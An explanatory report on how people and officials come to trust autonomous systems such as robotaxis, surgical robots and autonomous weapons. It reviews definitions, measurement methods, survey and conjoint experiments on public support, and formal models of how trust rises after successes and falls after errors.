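# Public and official trust in autonomous AI systems, and how demonstrations change it

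## What it means to trust an autonomous system, and how trust is measured

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. The most familiar example is the robotaxi, a driverless car that carries paying passengers. Surgical robots, weapons that select their own targets, and software that rules on benefit claims can also work this way, as can AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps. Passengers, surgeons, generals and parliaments may have to decide whether to let such systems act. Few of them can inspect how these systems work, so they rely largely on trust.

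Engineers and psychologists have studied trust in machines for about fifty years. In 1975, the engineer Thomas Sheridan argued that trust might govern people's dealings with automation much as it governs their dealings with each other. Much of the early research concerned operators, such as pilots and the staff of automated plants. Later research also covered people who would never operate a system but might ride in it, share a road with it or vote on it.

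### Trust, reliance, acceptance and support

One of the most widely used definitions of trust was written about colleagues and managers, not machines. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. Vulnerability is the most important part of this definition. In the paper's example, a boss who punishes everyone who brings bad news is predictable, but nobody trusts him with bad news. People can also cooperate without trust when nothing is at stake, or when some outside power would punish a betrayal.

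Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, applied the idea to machines but defined trust as an attitude instead of a willingness. They called it "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual stands to lose. On their account, beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, or willingness, to use it, and the intention may or may not lead to use. They placed trust at the attitude stage so that researchers would not credit it with effects that came from workload or lack of time. This distinction is sensible but hard to maintain in practice. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) points out that many questionnaires mix items about attitude with items about intention. A working definition close enough to both the attitude and willingness definitions is that trust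 is willingness to depend on a system when its failure would do harm.

For a commuter whose city has licensed robotaxis, trust is her willingness to sit in the back while the car turns across oncoming traffic, knowing that a mistake could injure her. Reliance is her actual use of the car, whatever she feels about it. Acceptance is her willingness to make the service one of her ways of getting home, and it depends on more than safety. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues, 2023) describes the Technology Acceptance Model, a standard psychological model that traces acceptance to how useful and how easy to use people find a technology. Support is her approval of robotaxis on the city's streets, which is a judgement about society rather than her own journey.

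These four can easily differ. She may trust the car but take the bus because it is cheaper, or ride in a car she distrusts because the last bus has gone. She may support the licence without ever riding in one, because her blind neighbour cannot drive, or ride every night and still sign a petition against the cars because her brother drives a cab.

Research on operators has found the same gaps. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, and found that on average the correlation between the two across people was quite low. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) cites work in which the two agreed closely, but also an experiment in which people answered comprehension questions with a chatbot's help. Their reported trust differed so much from their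 behaviour that the researchers coined the term "trust reliance paradox". Workload explains some of the gap between trust and dependence. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, write that an overloaded operator will probably rely on an automated assistant even without trusting it. Some people also use everyday AI tools that they do not much trust.

Trust may change behavior only when it crosses a threshold. Halvachi and colleagues use a critical trust level, below which people refuse a system's help. If a commuter's threshold is 5 on a ten-point scale, she keeps riding when her trust falls from 9 to 7 but stops when it falls from 6 to 4. A survey can therefore correctly show a drop in trust while ridership stays the same.

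### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also titled *Trust in Automation*, examined 101 papers containing 127 experiments and sorted the sources of trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with factors such as age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances. A commuter may be happy to ride in an autonomous vehicle on a clear afternoon but unwilling in fog with a child beside her. Learned trust comes from what she knows about the particular system. It includes initial learned trust, which exists before she uses the system, and dynamic learned trust, which rises or falls as she uses it.

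People who tend to trust automation are not necessarily gullible. In one experiment that Lee and See discuss, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while the others caught 18.7%. The result surprised the field. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

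Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, argue that the boundary between situational and learned trust is blurred and that researchers use the terms interchangeably. They prefer to distinguish the expectations people form before using a system from the adjustment that follows once they start using it. Their distinction is more useful for studying public opinion, because most of the public has never used the systems pollsters ask about and has only expectations to go on.

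A road study of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, illustrates how trust adjusts with experience. Fifteen drivers who had never used the system read the relevant part of the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Over the same period, they forgot limitations that they had read about in the manual but never met on the road. This loss of knowledge is a reason to be careful about treating rising trust as good news.

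### Calibrated trust and its two errors

Trust in a system is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability. Overtrust exceeds that reliability, and undertrust falls short of it. Lee and See give real examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so undermined their benefits.

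*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) reports an experiment whose figures can be used to quantify the two errors. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes. At each checkpoint they could accept the drone's automatic inspection or examine the image themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad, and Okamura and Yamada designed the images so that people working alone would be right more than 75% of the time. The table assumes a person who is right 75% of the time and knows it, and it uses invented figures for her estimates of the drone's accuracy.

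| Weather | Drone's reliability | Her estimate of it | Her choice | Right answers per 100 | Best she could have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 90% | Drone | 90 | 90 |
| Bad | 50% | 90% | Drone | 50 | 75 |
| Good | 90% | 60% | By hand | 75 | 90 |
| Good | 90% | 80% | Drone | 90 | 90 |

The second row shows overtrust, which leaves her with 25 fewer right answers in every hundred. The third row shows undertrust, which leaves her with 15 fewer. In the last row she underrates the drone by ten points but gets just as many answers right, because her estimate is still on the correct side of her own 75%. Okamura and Yamada's test for harmful overtrust uses the same comparison. The person must think the machine is better at the task than she is, and she must in fact be better than the machine. Her opinion of herself therefore matters as much as her opinion of the drone. Someone who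 underrates her own eyesight will hand over too many images even if she judges the drone correctly.

The screen showed the drone's current reliability throughout. Participants who saw only that indicator did not change their behaviour when they were overtrusting, but simple warnings at the right moment helped. Okamura and Yamada argue that bad calibration can last because people recalibrate when they meet new evidence, and they may not meet any until they change what they do. For example, someone who always inspects by hand never sees the drone succeed, and someone who refuses to ride in a robotaxi never sees it stop for a cyclist.

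Whether overtrust or undertrust is the greater concern depends on the system. Walker and colleagues argue that overtrust is the serious danger when a human driver must supervise the automation, and that undertrust becomes the main concern, though a milder one, when the car needs no driver. That seems right for a passenger, who has no driving to supervise. It is less convincing for the official who licenses the fleet, because the official can still overtrust the cars, and that mistake would affect everyone.

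### The machine, the company and the authority

A commuter who says she trusts robotaxis may mean that she trusts the car to brake for a pedestrian, the company to report a crash honestly, or the licensing authority to ground the fleet if crashes accumulate. Mayer and colleagues warned that researchers who don't specify the trusted party switch from one party to another without noticing.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence (meaning well towards the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to principles that this person accepts). This account fits organisations better than machines, because a braking system, unlike a company, has no good or bad intentions towards the people who use it. Lee and See adapted the scheme for automation by asking about performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Judging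 a system's purpose therefore still involves judging the intentions of the people who designed it.

Trust in one party need not carry over to another. Lee and See report workplace research in which trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's ability, integrity and benevolence, while trust in the organisation depended on whether employees felt that it was just and supported them. Similarly, someone can use an AI product every day and have little trust in the executives who sell it. But trust in an institution can extend to the people and products it approves. People trust an engineer they have never met because engineers are trained and regulated, and a respected licensing authority could give people the same reason to trust a robotaxi. An accident mainly affects trust in the machine. If the company then hides the accident, people also lose trust in the company, and in the authority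 if its inspectors miss the concealment.

### Staged, first-hand and reported demonstrations

In this report, a demonstration is any performance, good or bad, that people observe and take as evidence about a system. People see demonstrations in three ways, each of which gives them a different sample of what the system does.

In a staged demonstration, the organiser chooses the task, place and day, and has usually rehearsed. The audience is small and often important (officers, legislators, investors, journalists), though a video may reach many more people. They see a real but hand-picked performance. A success shows that the system can do the task at least once, but not how often it would succeed in everyday conditions, including bad weather.

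First-hand experience reaches one person at a time, and it includes the uneventful runs that nobody would stage or report. Its weakness is that it covers a narrow range of situations. Walker and colleagues argue that researchers should measure experience by the variety of situations met, not by hours or kilometres. By that measure, a driver who has covered a thousand kilometres of straight motorway is still a beginner.

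Reported demonstrations, which people learn of through the news and other people's stories, reach by far the largest audience, including people who have never been near the system. According to *Trust in automated vehicles*, the media and acquaintances play a large part in forming a driver's expectations before first use. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* (2021) likewise counts reputation, alongside first-hand interaction, as a source of learned trust. Editors choose unusual events, so they report accidents rather than safe arrivals. A publicised failure is an accident or error that people learn of through the news.

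Two honest observers can reach very different views of the same system from accurate information if neither has a fair sample. Suppose that a fleet makes 10,000 trips a day and one trip in 10,000 goes dangerously wrong. A rider who has taken 100 trips has about a 99% chance of never having seen a failure, while a newspaper reader in the same city could read about one every day.

### How researchers measure trust

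*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts measures of trust into self-report (asking people), behavioural and physiological. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a 12-item self-report questionnaire validated for current AI applications, and a three-item short form of it. Scores on both changed when experimenters made a system more or less trustworthy, and the short form predicted people's intention to rely on the system. The same review cautions that a high score does not establish good judgement, because the trust may be misplaced. Self-report is also subject to faulty recall and matches actual reliance imperfectly (*From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, 2025).

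Behavioural measures record what people do, such as whether they take the machine's advice, how often they switch it off, or how often a driver glances up to check the road. These measures avoid the problems of relying on words, but two people who both accept the machine's advice may think very differently of it. Physiological measures such as skin conductance track trust from moment to moment, but they usually need special equipment, so they are usually limited to the laboratory.

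Walker and colleagues advise measuring trust with a single question only when there is no alternative. National polls often have none, because questionnaire space is expensive. Much of the evidence on public trust in autonomous systems therefore comes from single questions, and their wording matters a good deal.

### What each research design can show about cause

Repeated polls, in which pollsters ask new samples of the public the same question over months or years, are the best evidence of whether opinion has changed. Two polls of 1,000 people can differ by about four percentage points through chance alone, so small changes are weak evidence of a shift in opinion. A large fall in trust after a crash does not prove that the crash caused it, since other things happened in the same months.

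In a before-and-after study, researchers question the same people before and after an experience, such as a first ride, so a change in the answers can't come from sampling different people. But they can't tell what would have happened without the ride. The fifteen drivers with cruise control all had the same treatment, so nobody can tell how their answers would have changed if they had only filled in the questionnaire ten times. People who volunteer for a driverless ride also probably liked the idea already, so comparing them with people who stayed at home produces a selection effect, a difference caused by who chose to join each group.

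Survey experiments randomly assign respondents to read different texts. Half might read about a crash and half something neutral. Because the assignment is random, any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce comes from the text. But the experiment measures the effect of a paragraph read with some attention and followed immediately by a question. People skim real news alongside other stories, and its effect may fade within a week.

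A conjoint experiment is a survey experiment that varies many features of a described system at once. Respondents might choose between two robotaxi services that differ at random in accident record, price, maker and whether a person monitors the car remotely. From thousands of choices, the researcher can estimate how much each feature affects which service people choose. The estimates apply only to the features and ranges of values tested, and the choices are hypothetical.

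Halvachi and colleagues used a related design, but with a simulation instead of a description. They showed 324 online participants a simulated smart home and varied how autonomous it was, how often it acted and how strongly its actions conflicted with the user's, for instance by switching off a light that the user had just switched on. These conflicts reduced trust and acceptance more when the home was more autonomous. A simulation gives people a better idea of what they are judging than a written description does, though online participants may still be distracted or skip the instructions. Participants also can't be harmed by a simulated home, which is a limitation under the definition that Mayer and colleagues gave, because trust in their sense has little role when people have nothing to lose.

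Field experiments assign real exposure at random. A researcher might offer free robotaxi rides to a randomly chosen half of a group of residents, then later compare the attitudes and travel of everyone in the two halves, including those who turned the offer down. This is the strongest evidence that experience changes attitudes, but it is expensive and limited to one city and one service. Researchers cannot assign real crashes at random, so the nearest substitute is a poll that happens to be under way when an accident occurs, which lets them compare people interviewed in the days before with those interviewed in the days after.

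## What people judge by before they have seen a system work

People who have never seen a driverless car or a robot surgeon work can still judge it by the job it would do, their experience of other technology, how often they think it would go wrong compared with a person, and how they feel about handing over control. Researchers have tested how much each of these matters, mostly on Americans and mostly with descriptions of imagined systems.

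### Vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence

In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) compared support for four uses of autonomous systems: vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence (protecting computer networks from attack). They surveyed two representative samples of 1,000 American adults, one in 2018 and one in 2020. Respondents rated their support from 1 (very unsupportive) to 4 (very supportive), so 2.5 is neutral.

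| Use | Support in 2018 | Support in 2020 | Rise in support from low to high familiarity with AI (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | 2.57 | 2.36 | 6% |
| Surgery | 2.48 | 2.37 | 10% |
| Vehicles | 2.35 | 2.41 | 9% |
| Weapons | 2.20 | 2.03 | Not significant |

Only one of the eight averages, cyber defence in 2018, is above neutral. Support rose only for vehicles, and the increase was too small to rule out chance. Weapons had the least support in both years, and respondents worried more about autonomous weapons endangering civilians than about the safety of anything else on the list.

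In 2020 the researchers scored each person's familiarity with AI from 0 to 5. People earned points for using AI at home or at work, for recognising that they use an algorithm when a service such as Netflix recommends a film, and for correctly answering two questions about machine learning. Nearly two thirds scored 0 or 1. Support for vehicles, surgery and cyber defence rose with the score, and using AI accounted for the rise much more than understanding it did. Correct answers to the knowledge questions made no difference to support for any use of AI, though Horowitz and colleagues concede that the questions may have been too hard.

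The researchers had predicted the exception for weapons. People know autonomous weapons from films and campaigns but will never operate one, so they learn little about drones from a good experience with a film recommendation. But the exception is weaker than it looks, because when the researchers split the score into its parts, people who used AI at home or at work supported autonomous weapons more than people who did not.

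The link between familiarity and support could be a selection effect, since people who like technology use more of it. Both surveys also predate ChatGPT, so "using AI" meant something narrower than it does now.

### Handing over control

Horowitz and colleagues also expected that people who already let somebody else do a task would more readily let a machine do it. They tested this by asking about ride-hailing apps. Among the 564 respondents who had never used one before the pandemic, 42% supported autonomous vehicles. Among those who had, support was above 60% at every level of use, even a few times a year. Users were still almost 20% more supportive after the researchers allowed for age, education, familiarity with AI and other differences, though they may simply be more open to new services.

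Autonomous surgery was not more popular than autonomous vehicles, although the same reasoning implied it should be, because nobody operates on themselves. After seeing this result, the researchers suggested that a passenger can change her mind during the ride or drive herself the next day, while a patient under anaesthetic can do nothing about the risk and never had the option of operating on herself. If they are right, people care more about whether they could step in than about whether they do the task themselves.

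People were also less willing to undergo robot surgery or ride in a driverless car themselves than to support others doing so. The gap shrank for cyber defence and reversed for weapons, but the question about "use" of weapons concerned a military mission in which the respondent's own body was not at risk.

*Algorithmic Aversion?*, an article on autonomous weapons by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), cites research in which people preferred a human doctor's diagnosis because they thought an algorithm could not allow for their particular circumstances. Better accuracy figures may do little to overcome this difficulty, which cars don't have, because patients can object that the figures describe other people. *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* (2025), summarising earlier studies, also lists healthcare, criminal justice and autonomous transport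 as fields where people trust AI less than they do for low-stakes work such as sorting data.

### The trust paradox

Support can run ahead of trust. Kreps, George and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*, ran a conjoint experiment with 1,008 Americans in October 2022. Each respondent read several descriptions of an AI system that varied at random in four ways:

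- its use (cars, armed drones, surgery, police surveillance or moderating social media)
- its autonomy (human control, full autonomy or a switch between the two)
- its accuracy (85%, 90% or 99%)
- who regulated it (government, industry or users)

After each description, respondents rated on a five-point scale how much they supported using AI for this purpose and how much they trusted it.

Support was higher than trust for every use. On a 0-to-1 scale, the gap ranged from 0.045 for social media to 0.059 for police surveillance, or about a fifth of a point on the original scale.

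Kreps and colleagues asked whether respondents supported a system's use in society, and deliberately did not ask whether they would use it themselves. Most of the answers did not express distrust. For the plainest case, a car under human control with 85% accuracy, average trust was 3.1 out of 5, slightly above neutral, and support was 3.3. The finding is therefore more modest than a willingness to use technology that people do not trust, which is how Kreps and colleagues present it and how *Beyond the machine*, a later paper on public trust in AI, describes it. Combined with the results of Horowitz and colleagues, it indicates that approval of a system's use in society is the easiest thing to get from the public, and a poor predictor of how many people will use the system themselves.

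Kreps and colleagues attribute the gap between support and trust to fear of missing out, a belief that benefits outweigh risks, the efficiency of AI and optimism about later versions. Their evidence comes from a second experiment, in which, by their own account, they did not study the gap directly. These factors had nearly the same relation to trust as to support, so they do little to explain why one is higher. Transparency about how a system works had no significant effect on either, although reviews of the field, including the one in *Beyond the machine*, usually list it among the foundations of trust.

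In the conjoint results, raising accuracy from 85% to 99% added about 0.39 points to support. Moving from human control to full autonomy lowered it by about 0.13, and systems that could switch between human and machine control got as much support as those under human control. Over the ranges tested, accuracy therefore affected support about three times as much as autonomy did. Armed drones got no less support than cars, which seems to contradict the surveys by Horowitz and colleagues. But two thirds of the drones described had a human in control at least part of the time, so the results are consistent with the public objecting more to autonomous killing than to armed drones.

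### Error rates compared with a human's

An accuracy of 99% means little unless we know how well a person would do. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested this comparison in June 2022 by asking 999 Americans about an imaginary United Nations operation against Boko Haram, an Islamist armed group, in Nigeria. A commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and has two drones. A human pilot chooses one drone's target, and a computer program chooses the other's. Either may mistake civilians for insurgents. Respondents read different information about this risk, then said which drone the commander should use.

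| Risk of hitting civilians, as described | Share preferring the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| No information | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | About 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | About 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | About 66% |

The first figure is published, and the others are calculated from the odds ratios in the article. The jump between the second and third rows is very large, but the difference between the third and fourth could be due to chance.

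The initial aversion comes partly from a belief that autonomous systems are less accurate. When the researchers gave another 300 Americans the same scenario without risk figures, the respondents put the chance of a mistaken strike at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. But this belief doesn't fully explain the aversion, because people who thought the risks equal still tended to choose the pilot. Most people do choose a machine that is modestly better than a human, at least when they accept the figures.

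People seem to ask for a much bigger margin from cars. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) calls the public's safety demands on self-driving cars extreme. One likely reason is familiarity. Driving kills many people, but Horowitz and colleagues suggest that it seems less dangerous than it is because nearly everyone does it. People who underestimate the risk from human drivers then hold self-driving cars to a higher standard. According to psychological experiments cited by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, people also forgive human errors more readily than a machine's, and they may turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

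A regulator compares a self-driving car with the average driver, but a driver deciding whether to give up the wheel compares it with herself. If she believes she has half as many crashes as average, she would judge a car that crashes 30% less often than the average driver to be 40% more dangerous than she is. If most drivers think this way, many of them must be wrong, but each would still turn down a car that would make the roads safer. The respondents choosing between drones were not giving up the controls, so they had no such comparison to make. That may be why a modest advantage was enough for most of them.

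### Responsibility and dignity

Critics of autonomous weapons often argue that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a machine's mistakes. To test whether this worries the public, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked people to choose between two drones, one of them autonomous. They told one group that the drones were equally risky and that military officers would be held responsible for any unlawful killing of civilians. This group was no more likely to choose the autonomous drone than people who were told only that the risks were equal.

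In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it harder to hold somebody legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but people who thought so were no less likely to choose it. Kreps and colleagues similarly found that support and trust did not depend on whether government, industry or users regulated a system. One sentence in a survey is a weak test of whether accountability matters to people, though. They might be more persuaded by real institutions that had punished someone for a machine's mistake than by a promise that somebody would be held responsible.

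The third objection is that a machine which kills people violates their dignity, because it can't understand what it is doing. A month after the experiment, the researchers asked 836 of the same respondents questions such as whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans and whether an automated execution device would violate a prisoner's dignity. Those who scored high on concern for dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, though the concern affected their choices less when that drone was the safer one. Few people seem to think about dignity unprompted. In the survey of 1,037, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two ways of being killed, although 41% thought death by computer program less ethical.

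These results seem at odds with the reasons people give pollsters. In a 2020 Ipsos poll cited in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, 66% of those who opposed autonomous weapons said the weapons would cross a moral line, 53% said they would be unaccountable and 42% said they might malfunction. In the experiment, information about error had the largest effect on people's preferences and information about accountability had none. Either people are poor judges of their own reasons, or those with moral objections kept preferring the piloted drone whatever they read. The second explanation is consistent with the data, since about a third of respondents preferred the human pilot even when he was much more likely to kill civilians.

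### How firm is opposition to autonomous weapons?

Public opinion on autonomous weapons matters for law as well as politics, because the Martens Clause, a provision of the law of war, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience". Campaigners for a ban cite polls as evidence of that conscience. In Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2018 poll, 61% of nearly 19,000 people opposed the weapons and 22% supported them. Americans opposed them by 52% to 24%, while Indians supported them by 50% to 37%. Human Rights Watch (2019), for which Ipsos conducted the poll, presented the result as a sign that the public expected governments to act.

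The political scientist Michael Horowitz had already objected to this use of polls. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), he called opposition "contextual" because support rises when people learn of a situation in which the weapons seem necessary. Later surveys support his view. In the 2020 survey by Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, support rose from 2.03 to 2.31 when the question specified a mission highly important to national security. A Gallup poll reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) found that 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinion shifted when respondents imagined another country developing them.

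Terrorists make unsympathetic targets, so the drone experiment may have exaggerated how easily people drop their objections. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues tested this in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China by telling some respondents that the enemy was a terrorist group and others that it was an aggressive state. The enemy's identity made no significant difference, according to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary from the Peace Research Center Prague, which Smetana heads. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had a similar effect in all four countries, though Chinese respondents were more supportive of the weapons overall.

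The largest recent survey suggests that opposition is even weaker. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,000 internet users between January and March 2026 in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom.

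The same people had strong principles on the subject, as the answers from four of the countries show.

| Country | Agreement that machines should never decide over life and death without human control (1–7) | Appropriateness of the fully autonomous defence system (1–7) | Respondents per 1,000 who rated the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.15 | 754 |
| France | 6.12 | 4.42 | 674 |
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 3.89 | 767 |
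| Italy | 6.14 | 4.65 | 747 |

The first two columns are hard to reconcile if taken literally. Some respondents may have pictured the system shooting down drones or missiles, not killing soldiers. The word "defence" probably also made the system more acceptable, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more principled resistance. It is also easy to agree with a moral statement when agreeing has no consequences. The last column shows that between a quarter and a third of people in these countries gave the system no rating, so many members of the public may have no settled opinion.

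Jungherr and colleagues then looked at who supported military AI. Belief that AI benefits society best predicted support across the six uses, followed by readiness to use military force. Moral opposition to autonomous killing barely predicted support for the six uses taken together, but it did predict lower ratings for the fully autonomous system. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. They may think their own country must not leave a dangerous technology to its enemies, which would fit the Gallup result, but the survey can't confirm this.

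The researchers draw different conclusions about how long opposition will last. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka expect the public to accept autonomous weapons that prove better than humans at telling civilians from fighters, and they warn that a ban based on public opinion might not last if that happens. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, find that more of the opposition is fixed. In two American surveys, they distinguished objections to the weapons themselves from objections to their possible effects, and identified which people held a moral conviction on the matter. Moral conviction was common, though some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Jungherr and colleagues expect public resistance to stay strongest against fully autonomous killing and not to extend to most other military AI.

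Much of this disagreement comes from how the questions are framed. A poll that asks whether people support or oppose autonomous weapons lets them reject the whole idea. The drone experiment did not, because somebody was going to fire a missile at the village either way, so people could choose the autonomous drone without wanting armies to own it. The experiment also presented the error rates as fact, whereas a real defence ministry would have to persuade people that its figures were true. Most current opposition does look conditional, but the condition is demanding, because the public would need evidence of fewer civilian deaths from a source it believes.

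### Jobs, fairness and politics

People can also oppose a machine that they expect to work well, for instance because it threatens their living. Horowitz and colleagues found that people in the ten states with the most car manufacturing were about 20% less supportive of autonomous vehicles, though this estimate is very uncertain. Fear for jobs doesn't explain this result well, because robotaxis threaten the jobs of drivers more directly than those of car workers. Support for autonomous surgery was also higher in the ten states with the most healthcare employment than elsewhere.

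Fear for jobs is widespread. In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, average agreement that AI is likely to cause widespread unemployment was 5.36 out of 7 in Britain and 5.47 in France. In Britain that was as high as agreement that people risk losing control over their lives to AI, and in France it was higher. The German average was lower, at 4.49, but Germans were asked about a stronger statement, that AI *will* destroy many jobs. These answers show that people expect AI to take jobs, but not that they distrust AI systems for that reason. The job question was one of four in the index of perceived risk, and people who scored higher on that index were slightly more supportive of military AI, a use that threatens few civilian jobs.

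The evidence is mixed on whether concern about unequal treatment affects people's views of autonomous systems. In the 2020 survey, non-white respondents were substantially less supportive of autonomous weapons and cyber defence, which Horowitz and colleagues had not expected and could not explain. Kreps and colleagues expected racial differences because they knew of research on algorithms that discriminate against black patients and in policing, but they found no significant ones.

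In 2020, Republicans were less supportive than Democrats of autonomous vehicles but more supportive of autonomous weapons, so a general trust or distrust of machines cannot explain both differences.

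## How trust moves after a success and after an error

When people watch a system work, each success or error is a small demonstration. Researchers track the effect by asking people after each trial how much they trust the system, instead of asking once at the end of an experiment.

In an early study, published in 1992, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Trust rose slowly while a pump worked and fell sharply both times it failed. There were only two faults in 50 trials, so the sharp falls might have been partly due to surprise.

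### Gains and losses, trial by trial

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) gave people many more errors to react to. Their 75 participants (average age 23) looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing about famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, they saw two pictures and chose the one they had seen before. An automated aid then recommended one of the two, and they made a final choice, learned whether it was right, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant's group. Participants knew that the aid was imperfect but didn't know its accuracy.

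| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Trust fell roughly three times as much after bad advice as it rose after good advice. The fairest comparisons hold the person's own choices constant. When the person was wrong both times, trust fell 4.2 points after bad advice and rose 1.6 after good advice. When the person was right both times, it fell 3.7 points after bad advice and rose 1.2 after good advice.

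The final outcome also affected trust, but only after bad advice. Among people who had first chosen correctly, trust fell by 5.0 points after the aid's error if they ended up wrong and by 3.7 if they ended up right. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, or judging a decision by how things turned out. But the larger drop may instead come from having been misled. There were only two pictures to choose from, so people who switched from the right one to the wrong one must have followed the bad advice, while those who finished right had ignored it.

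People also judged the aid against their own performance. Good advice raised their trust more when it corrected a mistake than when it confirmed an answer they already had. Bad advice seemed to reduce trust more when they had been right on their own, but that difference could be due to chance. If the same holds on the road, a competent turn by a robotaxi will raise a nervous driver's trust more than a skilled driver's.

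The size of these changes did not depend on how reliable the aid was. A less reliable aid made more errors, so average trust after the last trial was 57 in the 70% group, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group. Based on the averages in the table, an aid needs nearly three correct recommendations to make up for each wrong one. However, the participants had at most a five-dollar bonus at stake, and nobody knows whether the ratio would be the same for a system that could injure them.

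### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a formula for this process. It works like a running tally, in which α is the weight of a person's good experience and β the weight of her bad experience:

trust = α / (α + β)

The result lies between 0 (no trust) and 1 (complete trust). The starting values of α and β represent her attitude before the first trial. Each success adds w_s to α, and each failure adds w_f to β. Formally, her trust follows a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1, and the formula gives the average of that distribution.

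Suppose a new robotaxi rider starts with α = 4 and β = 2, with illustrative weights of w_s = 1 and w_f = 3. Her trust begins at 4/6, or 0.67. Five good rides raise α to 9 and her trust to 9/11, or 0.82. One bad ride then raises β to 5 and cuts her trust to 9/14, or 0.64, below where she began. She needs 14 more good rides to get back to 0.82.

The effect of a failure depends on when it happens:

| When the bad ride happens | Trust before | Trust after | Good rides needed to recover |
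|---|---|---|---|
| On the first ride | 0.67 | 0.44 | 6 |
| After 5 good rides | 0.82 | 0.64 | 14 |
| After 50 good rides | 0.96 | 0.92 | 81 |

The last column is w_f/w_s multiplied by the value of α/β just before the failure, rounded up. After a long good record, a failure lowers trust less, but trust takes longer to recover.

If the machine's reliability stays constant at r, trust eventually settles at r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f), whatever the starting values were. With the weights above, trust in a machine that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.75. If we read trust as an estimate of reliability, anyone who gives failures more weight than successes will keep undertrusting the machine, however long she uses it.

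If the formula is right, people can lose trust faster than they gain it even without a special bias against errors. When trust is at 0.75 and successes and failures carry equal weight, a failure lowers trust three times as much as a success raises it, because trust has further to fall than to rise. Yang and colleagues measured a ratio close to this. But the formula probably isn't the whole explanation. If it were, the ratio should have been smaller in the group with the least reliable aid, where trust was lowest, and they found no such effect.

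Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. Guo and Yang predicted each person's trust from the other 38 people's data, the person's own first ten ratings and one in every ten later ratings. The typical error was 0.072 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. Most participants behaved roughly as the model predicts, but the trust of some, whom Guo and Yang call oscillators, swung widely, and a few disbelievers hardly trusted the drones.

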